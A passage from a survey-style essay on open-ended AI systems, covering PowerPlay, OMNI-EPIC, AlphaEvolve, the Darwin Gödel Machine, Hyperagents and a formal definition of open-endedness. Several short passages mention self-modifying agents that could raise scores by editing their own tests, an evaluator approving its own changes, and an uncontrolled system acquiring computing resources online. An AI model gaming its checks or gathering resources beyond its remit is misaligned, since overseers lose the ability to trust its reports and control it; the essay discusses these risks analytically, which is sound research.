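Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a system that invents its own problems, drawing them, in the most general version, from everything that a computer can describe as a task. The system has a solver, which may be a program or a neural network, and a list of tasks that the solver can already do. It searches for a pair consisting of a new task and a change to the solver, and accepts the first pair that meets three conditions:

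1. The old solver cannot do the new task.
2. The changed solver can.
3. The changed solver can still do every task on the list.

The new task then joins the list, and the search starts again.

Schmidhuber argues that searching for pairs of tasks and solvers can be much easier than searching for solvers alone, even though there are many more pairs, because the system can pick a simple task whose solution is easy to find. This is a good reason to want a large space of tasks, but it doesn't require an infinite one.

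The search tries short, quick candidates first. In *First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012), each candidate is a string of bits, and in phase *m* a candidate of length *l* may run for 2<sup>*m* − *l*</sup> steps. In phase 10, a candidate of 3 bits gets 128 steps and one of 10 bits gets a single step. Each new phase doubles every candidate's step limit. If nothing simpler succeeded first, the search would eventually reach any candidate, but every ten extra bits make the wait about a thousand times longer. Schmidhuber lists this preference for easy tasks as a drawback, because a long supply of them could keep the system from hard ones, at least for a time.

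A space of all computable tasks also contains endless trivial ones. PowerPlay has some protection against these, because it doesn't count tasks the solver can already do, and a solver that has learned to copy one pattern can probably copy others. Doing an old task with less time or memory does count as new, but Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum saving to prevent an endless series of tiny improvements.

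Even with every computable task available, he expected the system to find it "more and more difficult to invent novel tasks without forgetting previous solutions". The difficulty comes from the third condition. A solver of limited size has to make room for each new skill while keeping all the old ones, so it can slow the search long before the tasks run out.

The first experiments were very small. In the main one, a network with 80 neurons between its inputs and outputs moved a viewing window around a single photograph of the city of Lugano. Each task was to respond to a given input by moving the window, halting, and ending in a particular internal state. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the network learned 340 tasks it had invented. Only 67 were new sequences of actions, and the other 273 simplified the network. A new skill changed 2.9 of the 1,120 connections on average, so the network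 reused most of what it had learned.

The procedure worked, but nothing in a still photograph makes one path of the window more interesting than another. The experiment also fell far short of the general framework, in which the user decides how much of the task space to make available. Schmidhuber thought a fully general version would have few limits apart from computability, and advised against running one uncontrolled on the internet, where it might acquire more computing resources.

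### "Darwin Complete"

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes that researchers build algorithms that generate general AI instead of designing it by hand. Such an algorithm would learn the neural network's structure, how the network learns, and the environments it trains in. Clune considers the environments the least understood of the three. He helped develop POET, and he faults its encoding because it cannot produce doors, swimming, chess, mathematics, sound or smell.

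He calls an encoding *Darwin Complete* if it "can create any possible learning environment". The term is modeled on "Turing complete" and refers to Darwin because such an encoding would include all the environments that made natural evolution successful, along with many more.

Darwin Completeness is a much stronger property than having an unbounded search space. Enhanced POET's networks could grow without limit, but they could only generate terrain. A Darwin Complete encoding must also cover what the domain fixed in earlier systems, including the physics, the senses and the reward. The definition leaves "possible environment" unspecified, but it is usually taken to mean one that a computer can simulate. Under that reading, any Turing-complete language qualifies in principle. The encoding itself sets no limit, though a real machine's finite memory still restricts what it can run.

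Clune's own candidate was a neural network that generates training data or whole environments for another network. In an early test, it generated images to teach a second network to recognise handwritten digits. People could not recognise the images as digits, yet the second network learned to recognise real digits from them four times faster than it did from real examples. An expressive encoding can evidently contain useful things that no designer would have thought of. But the generator had a fixed target, so the test could not show whether such a system would keep producing new things.

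Clune acknowledged that these networks might be so expressive that nobody could search the space effectively, and suggested confining environments to a physics simulator based on the laws of our world. This would shrink the space and make the resulting skills more relevant and easier for people to understand. It would also give up Darwin completeness, a concept Clune invented but was apparently willing to abandon if the search required it.

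Clune had not settled on a way to choose among environments, but his preferred idea was to reward an environment if agents trained elsewhere master it faster than beginners do and still have something to learn there. The first condition would exclude a world whose arbitrary rules have nothing in common with those of any other world, however novel it was.

### Inventions that stay in the world

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) makes the fullest argument for code. It distinguishes two kinds of open-endedness, which are separate from the strong and weak forms of the claim about search spaces. In *weak open-endedness*, a system makes new and interesting discoveries for a while, then plateaus as the possibilities run out. A system with *strong open-endedness* never plateaus, so its products would still be becoming more interesting after a million years.

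They think that nature may have achieved the strong kind, but that no algorithm has come close. They write that artificial demonstrations "slow down and eventually end", citing Enhanced POET and a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which agents learned to build shelters out of blocks. For Enhanced POET, the end is a prediction, because its count of new courses was still rising when the published runs stopped.

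Lehman and colleagues suspect that artificial environments are what limit open-endedness. If a world offers only a finite number of experiences, even the best algorithm will exhaust it, so the world has to be able to keep changing. On Earth, much of the change since intelligence evolved has come from things that people make, which Lehman and colleagues call *detached conditional things*. They are detached because they exist apart from their makers and can outlast them, and conditional because they were made in response to what was already there. For example, people had a reason to invent keys once there were doors, and lock picks once there were keys.

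Settled creatures in Chromaria changed their world in a similar way, but new bodies took generations to evolve, while an inventor can change the world many times in one lifetime.

For this to continue indefinitely, agents need a format that can specify inventions of any complexity, and Lehman and colleagues propose computer programs. Engineers already use code to lay out computer chips and instruct 3-D printers, and a program can itself be an invention. Earlier encodings could be universal for one part of the world, such as the shape of the ground, but gave no principled way to add other parts.

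This argument has two weak points. First, it assumes that systems stop because they exhaust their environments, which Lehman and colleagues state only as a possibility. POET without transfers stalled well inside its search space, so systems can stop for other reasons. Second, a format that can describe any invention doesn't guarantee a world in which those inventions do something. A program can describe the shape of a key to any precision, but the key is useless unless the physics of the world lets a bolt hold a door shut and lets a turning key move the bolt. A universal format for inventions therefore doesn't remove the limits of a fixed domain.

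### Walking robots written in Python

Researchers had been evolving programs for decades before this without producing open-ended systems. In *genetic programming*, the subject of a 1992 book by John Koza, the computer makes random changes to programs and keeps the better ones. One obstacle is that researchers usually have to choose the available instructions for each problem, which restricts what can evolve. The bigger obstacle is that a random change to working code usually breaks it.

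Lehman and colleagues demonstrated this with a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs and tried to repair them all with a single mutation. As the number of bugs rose, the success rate of random mutation fell exponentially, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 attempts. An exponential fall is expected if the repairs are independent. If a random edit had one chance in a hundred of fixing any given bug, it would have one in ten billion of fixing five at once. A language model with 300 million parameters, trained on changes that human programmers had made to their code, could repair all five, even though the correct program was equally expressible in both cases.

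They then used the same model to evolve robots in Sodarace, a two-dimensional world. Each robot consists of point masses joined by springs, some of which lengthen and shorten rhythmically to make it move. The system evolves Python programs that build these robots. At each step, it picks a program from an archive and gives the model a brief instruction to change it. The system runs the new program, and a simulator measures how far the resulting robot travels over flat ground.

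The archive is a grid that divides height, width and mass into 12 ranges each, which gives 1,728 niches. Each niche holds only the best robot of its size. This method, called MAP-Elites, is meant to collect good designs that differ from each other.

Of the four starting programs, one built a square, one arranged masses in a circle, and two placed masses and springs according to a mathematical function of their position. Lehman and colleagues ran the system three times from each, with 1,024,000 evaluations per run, and the runs generally nearly filled the grid. Those that started from the square took longer to reach the heavier niches, because the program first had to acquire loops, or functions that call other functions, to join many squares together. Loops give code an advantage over a list of parts, since one small edit to a loop can add a dozen parts in a regular pattern.

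The model also improved after further training on the edits accepted into the grid, filling more niches and producing better robots. Preliminary tests suggested that more rounds of this training would bring diminishing returns.

Python is a universal encoding, but every program in this experiment had to return a list of masses and springs. The interface limited how many springs could attach to one mass and how strong they could be, and it kept masses a minimum distance apart. All the springs had the same period, and the physics and the ground never changed.

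The grid was an even tighter limit. It had only 1,728 niches, so the number filled had to level off, whatever the encoding could express. Once every niche was full, the system could only replace a robot with a better one of about the same height, width and mass. It would discard a robot that moved in an entirely new way if a faster one occupied the same niche.

Some good designs were also hard to find again. A wheel-shaped robot evolved in an early run, and wheels later proved particularly good on bumpy ground. No wheel appeared in the runs that Lehman and colleagues used for their final experiments, although the encoding could express one.

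In the last part of the project, Lehman and colleagues trained language models on the evolved programs, then taught the models by trial and error to design a robot for a given terrain. The models produced very short robots for a tunnel, for example. The theory requires this kind of invention in response to surroundings. But the robots did not remain in a shared world where other agents could build on them, so the experiment never tested the mechanism that was supposed to keep invention going. Lehman and colleagues themselves describe the domain as "not open-ended".

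### OMNI-EPIC: writing the task as well

In Sodarace, code described only the robot. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses code to describe the task, including the objects, how they move, the reward and the test of success. This makes the space of tasks enormous, but most of these tasks are worthless. For example, a robot could keep learning forever to kick a ball into a goal from slightly different positions.

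Formulas for "interesting" have tended to fail, because a system that optimises one finds things that score well without being interesting. *OMNI* (2023) introduced a different solution, using a language model to judge what is interesting. Because the model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, its judgements should partly reflect what people find worthwhile. The original system judged only a narrow, predefined range of tasks. OMNI-EPIC judges tasks in the same way but has a language model write them in Python.

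The system works through the following steps:

1. **Proposal.** An archive stores the tasks so far, both solved and failed, beginning with three descriptions written by the researchers. The system picks one at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it. A language model reads these and proposes a new task in words, which should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
2. **Code.** A language model turns the description into Python. If the code produces errors, the model sees the error messages and tries again, up to five times.
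3. **Interest filter.** A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards it if it is not interestingly new.
4. **Training.** A simulated robot learns the task by trial and error. It starts from the network that solved the most similar earlier task.
5. **Test.** The system checks whether the robot has succeeded. If not, the language model may change the reward or simplify the world, and the robot tries again. After a set number of failures, the task goes into the archive as failed.

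The filter in step 3 is necessary because the model that proposes tasks is given only a few of the earlier ones and could repeat one of the others. Faldor and colleagues compare this to scientists, who get ideas from a small part of the literature and then check whether anyone has already published them.

The code consists of five main functions. For a bridge with moving segments, they might do the following:

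| Function | Purpose | On the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| `reset` | Sets up the start of an attempt | Puts the robot at one end and the segments in position |
| `step` | Updates the world | Moves the robot and the segments |
| `reward` | Gives the score from which the robot learns | Rewards progress across the bridge |
| `terminated` | Ends the attempt | Stops when the robot falls off |
| `get_success` | Decides whether the robot has done the task | Checks whether the robot has reached the far end |

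The reward is separate from the success test because the reward is meant to help the robot learn. A reward for running might include points for speed and rhythmic leg movements, while the test only has to check how far the robot got. The robot doesn't learn from the test, so it has less opportunity to exploit errors in it.

In one run, robots had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then generated a bridge with both, and a robot already trained on the moving segments learned to cross it. When a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks. It can therefore use failed tasks, which minimal criterion coevolution would have deleted.

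### How long the novelty lasted

In their long run of 200 iterations, Faldor and colleagues trained no robots and assumed that robots could learn every task. The system generated tasks with moving platforms, levers and buttons, although nothing moved in the three initial tasks. It also produced clusters of close variants, such as fetching one object or several, with a time limit of three or five minutes. The run is evidence that the language model proposes varied tasks, but it doesn't show how many of them a robot could have learned.

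Training took a lot of computation, so the five runs that included it were short. In the one that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, robots solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected 1. In a study with 50 participants, people's judgements agreed with the success test 72.7% of the time, so some of the tasks counted as solved may not have been.

The researchers also tested two reduced versions of the system. One had no archive. The other had no interest filter, and its prompts no longer asked for interesting tasks. The comparisons used two measures:

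| Measure | How it works | Runs per version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Places each task's description and code on a two-dimensional map and counts the occupied cells | 3, without training | Full system higher than both reduced versions, p < 0.05 |
| Progress | Counts tasks as ANNECS does, but only if a language model finds them interesting compared with those already solved | 5, with training | Full system higher than both reduced versions, p < 0.05 |

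The diversity result is weaker than it looks because it compares only three full runs with three runs of a reduced version. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every full run had beaten every reduced run, an exact one-sided test could not give a p-value below 0.05. The published p-value presumably comes from an approximation or from pooling the two reduced versions. The progress result compares five runs with five, which allows 252 divisions, so it can be more convincing statistically.

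The progress measure has a different problem. It uses a language model to judge whether tasks are interesting. One of the two reduced versions differs from the full system in that it isn't prompted for interesting tasks, so some of the full system's advantage over that version is built into the measure.

All three versions wrote their tasks in Python, so the comparisons support the archive and the interest filter but don't test code as an encoding. One could test this by running the same system with a language model that only fills in numbers in a fixed template, such as the height of a wall or the speed of a platform. If that system's progress levelled off while the original's continued, the use of code would explain the difference.

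Faldor and colleagues report that progress rose steadily "for as long as we could afford to run it", and call this a new high point for the field. But the original POET's count also rose for a long time before it levelled off, despite its narrow encoding. A rising curve over a few short runs therefore can't show whether progress will level off, or when.

### What the code could not reach

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that OMNI-EPIC is not Darwin Complete. All its code had to run in one physics simulator, PyBullet, and inherited that simulator's assumptions. The robot in the experiments, modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, had six possible actions: doing nothing, going forward or backward, turning either way, and jumping. The system can work with other robots, but this one could not grasp anything. A task could involve a lever only if the robot could operate it by bumping into it or the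 code moved it when the robot came close. Even in a world full of complex machinery, a task might therefore require little more than driving to the right place.

The language model's bias is a less visible limit. In principle, the model can write far more programs than any run could test, but it assigns almost all of them negligible probability and mostly produces ones that resemble what people have written. The interest filter has much the same bias. It would probably reject a strange task whose value became clear only later, even though such tasks can be the most useful stepping stones.

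Faldor and colleagues can't rule out that the model was reproducing environments from its training data, though they searched for the same environments online and found none. They hypothesise that a growing archive of discoveries could lead the model well beyond what humans have written. A run of 200 tasks is too short to test this hypothesis, but a longer run could test it if the researchers checked whether late tasks were still becoming less like human examples or only recombining them.

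Faldor and colleagues suggest making the system Darwin Complete by letting it write any code, including new simulators. It could then change the physics and the robot's body along with the task. This would also remove a safeguard, since a fixed simulator restricts what the generated code can do. The language model would still determine which of the new worlds the system visited, which may be why they add that this step will require smarter models.

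AC/DC, the 2026 system that evolves language models alongside their tasks, also uses code in its tasks and has no robot or physics simulator to limit it. Its models kept improving during the runs, but that doesn't show whether the system was still producing new kinds of tasks by the end.

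## Code evolution and self-modifying agents: an open encoding with a fixed test

AC/DC evolves language models on tasks that contain code. Related systems evolve the code itself, using a language model to rewrite programs and a test to select which versions to keep. A general-purpose language such as Python leaves the encoding open, but people still write the test and state the problem.

### AlphaEvolve

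*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves a program its user supplies. The user marks the blocks of code that may change and writes a function called `evaluate`, which runs the program and returns one or more scores. In each cycle, the system takes a program from its database, gives it to a Gemini model along with some earlier attempts, applies the changes the model suggests, and stores the new version with its score or scores.

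AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% of a set of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Volker Strassen's 1969 method in that setting. Google also used it for practical work, such as scheduling jobs in its data centres.

A diagram of AlphaEvolve carries the label "Human defines 'What?'", and the system works out how. Because the scoring has to be automatic, Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments. Defining the "what" can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Customers of the commercial version likewise provide working code and their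 own evaluation metrics, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve evolves programs that solve a given problem, while *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves the program that does the rewriting. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead.

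A run starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The following steps then repeat:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

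After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. The archive helped because weak agents can have stronger descendants. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

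SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. Zhang and colleagues chose it believing that every task was solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). These faults cast more doubt on the 50% score than on the improvement, since the first and last agents used the same language model and faced the same kind of test. But they do show that an agent optimised against a fixed test can be marked down for correct solutions.

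The language model also limited the agents' performance. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent's score rose to 59.5% with no change to its code. The original agent scored 19% with the newer model, no better than with the old one, so the evolved code mattered too.

### Hyperagents

Several successors change how the search works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

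In the DGM, a fixed procedure written by the researchers drafts the instructions for each self-modification. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this system to DGM-Hyperagents, which combines the code that solves tasks and the code that makes modifications into a single program that can edit all of itself.

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The marked blocks of a user's program | The rest of the program, the evaluation function, the language models |
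| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and way of working | The benchmark, the language model, the choice of parents, the drafting of instructions |
| DGM-Hyperagents | All of the above that belongs to the agent, plus the procedure for modifying it | The evaluator, the tasks, the language model, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

On Polyglot, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the DGM had. Outside programming, it learned to predict with 71% accuracy whether conferences had accepted research papers, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The starting accuracy was zero, but only because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would have scored about 50%.

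The best evidence that the system had learned how to improve comes from a transfer experiment, in which agents evolved on paper review and robotics built graders for mathematical proofs. After 50 rounds, the graders' median accuracy was 63%, while the original agent's attempts stayed at zero. Transferring only the code that makes modifications worked almost as well (62%), so the benefit came from that code.

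The advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the agents could also keep modifying themselves, those with transferred code reached 64% and those without it 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds, and suggest the fixed tasks and evaluation as a possible cause.

Their grading results point to another cause. A grader designed by other researchers scored 67% on the same test, and a run that started from it reached 70%. The system could therefore express better graders than its typical run from scratch had found, and the evaluator would have accepted them. The comparison is rough because the test had only 100 questions. On the full benchmark, the improved grader scored 60.1% and the original 56.1%.

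*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and a similar system as "fully open-ended", but Hyperagents' creators claim less. They write that their experiments do not establish unbounded improvement, and that every system has some fixed boundary, which their system only moves outward.

### Can random sampling do as well?

All these systems have elaborate ways of choosing parents and reusing earlier work. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested how much this complexity contributes by comparing the systems with two simple methods. *Random sampling* asks a language model for many programs independently and keeps the best. *Sequential sampling* generates a batch of programs, then shows the model three random programs from that batch that ran successfully, regardless of their scores, and asks for another batch.

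They tested these methods in four areas. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so the main opponent was ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system.

| Area | Opponent | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | Random sampling matched or beat it on 4, sequential sampling on 6 |
| Agents for competition mathematics | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | 50 agents tested for random sampling, about 60 for ShinkaEvolve, up to 90 for ADAS | Random sampling was level with ShinkaEvolve |
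| Ten machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours per competition | Random sampling matched or beat it on 2, sequential sampling on 6 |
| Ten hard optimisation problems | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs per problem | Both simple methods beat it on 8 |

The mathematical problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper. In circle packing, for example, a program has to fit 26 circles into a square without overlap and maximize the sum of their radii. All the methods that Gideoni and colleagues ran used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert advice. The AlphaEvolve column gives that system's published results, which came from an unknown and probably much larger budget.

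| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
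| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing, 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

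Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems. But the evidence against elaborate search is less complete than these counts suggest. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because runs were expensive, and plain random sampling lost to ShinkaEvolve on five problems and to AIDE in eight competitions.

The clearest exception is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. People had found an arrangement of 592 before AlphaEvolve found one of 593, but none of the $20 searches got past 438. Gideoni and colleagues think that all the methods would probably reach the same limit with enough money. On this problem the searches were still far from that limit, so a better search method, more expert advice or a larger budget could have made a big difference.

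They do cite later support at larger budgets. In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open theorems, with a budget of hundreds of dollars per experiment. *CodeEvolve* (2025), however, reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source rival on six of nine problems under matched conditions. That suggests the design of an elaborate system can matter, whether or not the best design beats plain sampling by much.

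In the second area, the problem was a noisy evaluator. The methods designed agents that call a small language model up to ten times to answer a question from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They selected agents by their scores on the 2024 questions, but with only 90 answers per agent, luck had a large effect on those scores. On the 2025 questions, every selected agent did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. When the researchers retested the most promising agents more thoroughly, random sampling found one about as good as a vote among ten answers. A larger space of programs would not have fixed the noise, and would only have added chances to select an agent that had scored well by luck.

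### A better question gained more than a better search

Gideoni and colleagues then changed one of the problems, the uncertainty inequality. It concerns how early a function can stop taking negative values if its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves, must also stop early. Each suitable function gives an upper bound on a certain constant, and the aim is to make this bound as small as possible. Mathematicians had obtained 0.3523 by adding up four standard building blocks, called Hermite polynomials, in carefully chosen proportions. AlphaEvolve and the three methods in the new study searched for better proportions, and all reached 0.3521.

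The new formulation allowed eight building blocks. It also rescaled them, because the old scaling caused numerical errors with more complicated polynomials. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. Searching within the old formulation had improved the result by 0.0002, and changing the formulation improved it by a further 0.0039, about 20 times as much.

The researchers also made three other problems more restrictive. With circle radii capped at 0.1, all the methods reached 2.514 on circle packing, compared with about 2.64 normally. The other two problems ask for a step function, whose graph is made of flat segments. Limiting the function to ten steps worsened the best result from about 0.896 to 0.868 on the second autocorrelation inequality, and from 0.3809 to 0.3824 on Erdős' problem. The methods again did about equally well.

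These experiments come close to isolating the effect of the search space, which the comparison of POET and Enhanced POET did not do, because they change the space and keep the search methods the same. They support the view that the space limits the result, but they don't show that it must be unbounded, since eight building blocks are still a fixed number. The larger space was also usable only with the rescaling, and the researchers ran into numerical trouble again when they tried to go beyond eight blocks.

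The same result also counts against relying on a universal encoding. The programs were in Python before and after the change, and Python could always have expressed a function with eight building blocks, but the old evaluator accepted only the proportions of four building blocks. Even an ingenious program could only supply those numbers, so it would have scored the same as a one-line program that supplied the same ones. Python programs in Sodarace were similarly restricted to returning masses and springs.

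Gideoni and colleagues conclude that code evolution in general shows only "a confined form of open-endedness" because the systems don't change the most important parts of the problem, even though, as advocates point out, the encoding is Turing complete. For example, people had to notice that four building blocks were too few. Gideoni and colleagues report that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, also found that a good formulation could decide whether the system improved a bound or got stuck.

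As Taylor argued, a fixed test can also end progress, however large the search space is. The sum of the radii of 26 circles packed in a square has a maximum. Once a program reaches it, later programs may reach it in different ways, but none can score higher.

### Too remote, or outside the model

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, offer a more precise way to describe what a search misses. In their system, a language model proposes designs, and a statistical model called a *surrogate* predicts each design's score and how uncertain the prediction is. This helps the system decide which designs deserve an expensive test. They give two reasons why a design may lie beyond the search:

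- The space is so large that the current search can't reach the design.
- The design lies outside the range the surrogate can model, so any prediction about it is meaningless.

Antibody design, one of their test problems, illustrates the difference. There are 20<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>13</sup>, possible chains of ten amino acids. A system that tests 200 of them leaves nearly all untested, even if the surrogate can predict sensibly for every one. If the best antibody needs a structural feature that the surrogate doesn't take into account, testing more chains like those already tested won't reveal that feature.

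Yu and colleagues reserve the word *discovery* for a step that changes what the search can express, reach or model. Testing an uncertain design that the surrogate already covers is *exploration*. By this standard, finding better proportions of four polynomials was exploration, and the researchers made a discovery when they moved to eight. The evaluator had excluded the eight-polynomial functions, whatever a surrogate might have predicted about them, which is a third way to miss a design.

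Yu and colleagues' system did better than a language model working alone. On antibodies, it achieved 18.2% lower average binding energy (lower is better) after 200 tests. In a search for better programs to train neural networks, it reduced the error measure by about 2.4 times as much. But these figures measure the quality of the designs, which both discovery and exploration can improve. Yu and colleagues also leave aside scientific problems for which nobody can yet specify the search space, the objective or how to evaluate an answer, so their form of open-ended search still starts from a test that somebody has defined.

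### Letting the system change its tests

Researchers who build self-modifying agents largely accept that fixed tests are a limit. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues propose evolving the tasks along with the agents, so that self-improvement would no longer serve a single objective. The *Hyperagents* paper extends this proposal to the evaluators and to parent selection.

Researchers also have reasons for not yet letting these systems edit their own tests. A system that can do so can raise its score by making the test easier. Zhang and colleagues kept their system from modifying its evaluator partly to prevent this, partly for safety, and partly because scores from different runs would otherwise not be comparable. A trustworthy fixed test also lets AlphaEvolve use a language model that often makes mistakes, because the evaluator catches them, and a mathematician can check a packing of circles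 without knowing how the program found it.

So far, the evidence from these systems concerns the choice of parents. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with random parent selection and let the agents rewrite the selection rule. In every run, the agents soon came up with versions of a well-known method that balances choosing high-scoring options against choosing those tried less often. The table gives the average results on paper review and robotics.

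| How the system chose parents | Score after evolution |
|---|---|
| At random throughout | 0.428 |
| By a rule the agents could rewrite | 0.491 |
| By the researchers' own rule | 0.532 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment shows that agents can alter this part of the process without breaking it, but they did not improve on the human design. The tasks and evaluator stayed the same throughout, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether changing them would delay the plateau.

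OMNI-EPIC and AC/DC come closer, since both write new tasks along with the code that scores them. But researchers chose the rules for accepting a task, including the use of a language model to judge novelty. If a system could rewrite those rules too, something would still have to decide whether the new rules were better than the old. Zhang and colleagues describe the same regress in self-improvement, where adding a level to improve the improver only moves the fixed part up a level. Their approach is to merge the levels into one program that can edit itself. Nobody has yet shown that this works for an evaluator, which could then approve its own changes.

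## The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) define a system as open-ended only relative to an outside observer, who watches its artifacts and tries to predict later ones. Using an outside observer keeps the system from approving its own work. The observer has to decide how to score the predictions without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise the observer could ignore the system's artifacts, make up better ones and credit them to the system.

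The definition serves a larger argument about *artificial superhuman intelligence* (ASI), which runs roughly as follows:

1. ASI, by definition, can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People and societies acquire new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. Anything that outperforms people across the board must therefore be capable of open-ended invention too.
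4. So any ASI must be open-ended.

Hughes and colleagues state the first two steps and the conclusion but leave the third step implicit. They also make an argument about how to build such a system. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data, learn from a fixed dataset. People seldom record how inventions and ideas came about, so nobody could efficiently collect in advance the data that might teach a model to be inventive. Hughes and colleagues therefore expected the gains from training ever larger models on passive data to level off soon, short of ASI. They proposed combining foundation models with algorithms that generate and test new artifacts.

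None of these steps refers to the size of a search space. The argument supports the claim that superhuman AI needs an unbounded search space only if open-endedness, as defined in the paper, requires one.

### Novelty, learnability and the observer

The system produces a sequence of artifacts. After seeing the first *t* of them, the observer predicts a later one, number *T*, and incurs a loss ℓ(*t*, *T*), which is larger the worse the prediction. E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] is the average loss over everything that depends on chance. In a restatement of the definition, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) specifies that this average covers randomness in the system and in the observer. A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets two conditions:

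- **Novelty.** For every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- **Learnability.** For every *T* and all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Novelty means that if an observer stops learning at any point, there will always be a later artifact that it finds harder to predict than the current one. Learnability means that each new artifact the observer sees improves its predictions of later ones.

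Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student at one research lab who reads another lab's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and current particle physics harder still. Reading the papers in order makes each new one easier to predict. The definition has no separate condition for interest because the loss already reflects what the observer cares about. For example, the student can ignore a paper's font but pay close attention to its method.

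A television showing random static is learnable but not novel. The observer gradually learns the statistics of the static, and after that every picture is equally hard to predict. If someone keeps switching to channels with arbitrary new statistics, the observer may be surprised each time, but the sequence isn't learnable because watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

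Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A machine that designs aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from the designs, or for an alien expert, who would find nothing new in them. Others have since applied the definition to their own systems. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and argues that the method satisfies the definition.

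### With and without a time limit

Every real observer has a *horizon*, a time after which it stops watching. Hughes and colleagues call a system *finitely* open-ended if it meets the conditions up to a stated horizon, and *infinitely* open-ended if it meets them no matter how distant the horizon is. They describe AdA as finitely open-ended.

The finite version can't apply literally to what the observer sees, because the last artifact before the horizon isn't followed by a less predictable one that the observer can see. We have to either read the condition as a general rise in novelty up to the horizon or let the less predictable artifact come after the horizon.

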